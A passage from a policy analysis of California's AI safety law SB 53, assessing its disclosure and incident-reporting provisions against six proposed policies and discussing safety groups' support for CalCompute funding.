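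Measured against their six policies, SB 53 did best on disclosure. It created a narrow form of incident reporting and a little government expertise, but no mandatory audits, no programme to improve measurement and no new right for victims to sue. Arnold and Toner expected serious opposition to incident tracking especially, and wanted a public system with investigative powers, like the one in aviation. California's system is mostly confidential, and the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it no new power to investigate them. The more pessimistic half of the forecast was also only partly right. Industry weakened these laws but hasn't overpowered their supporters, as the Senate showed when it voted 99 to 1 to preserve state AI laws.

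The best evidence that the Californian agreement is more than verbal is that safety groups backed funding for the cluster even though they already had their half of the law. UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* lists Encode and Secure AI among the supporters of the funding campaign, alongside Economic Security Project and TechEquity. Lending a name to a campaign takes little effort, however, and it would be stronger evidence if a safety group spent its own lobbying time on chips for universities. Safety groups will have an opportunity to do so with the incoming governor's first budget, due in January 2027.
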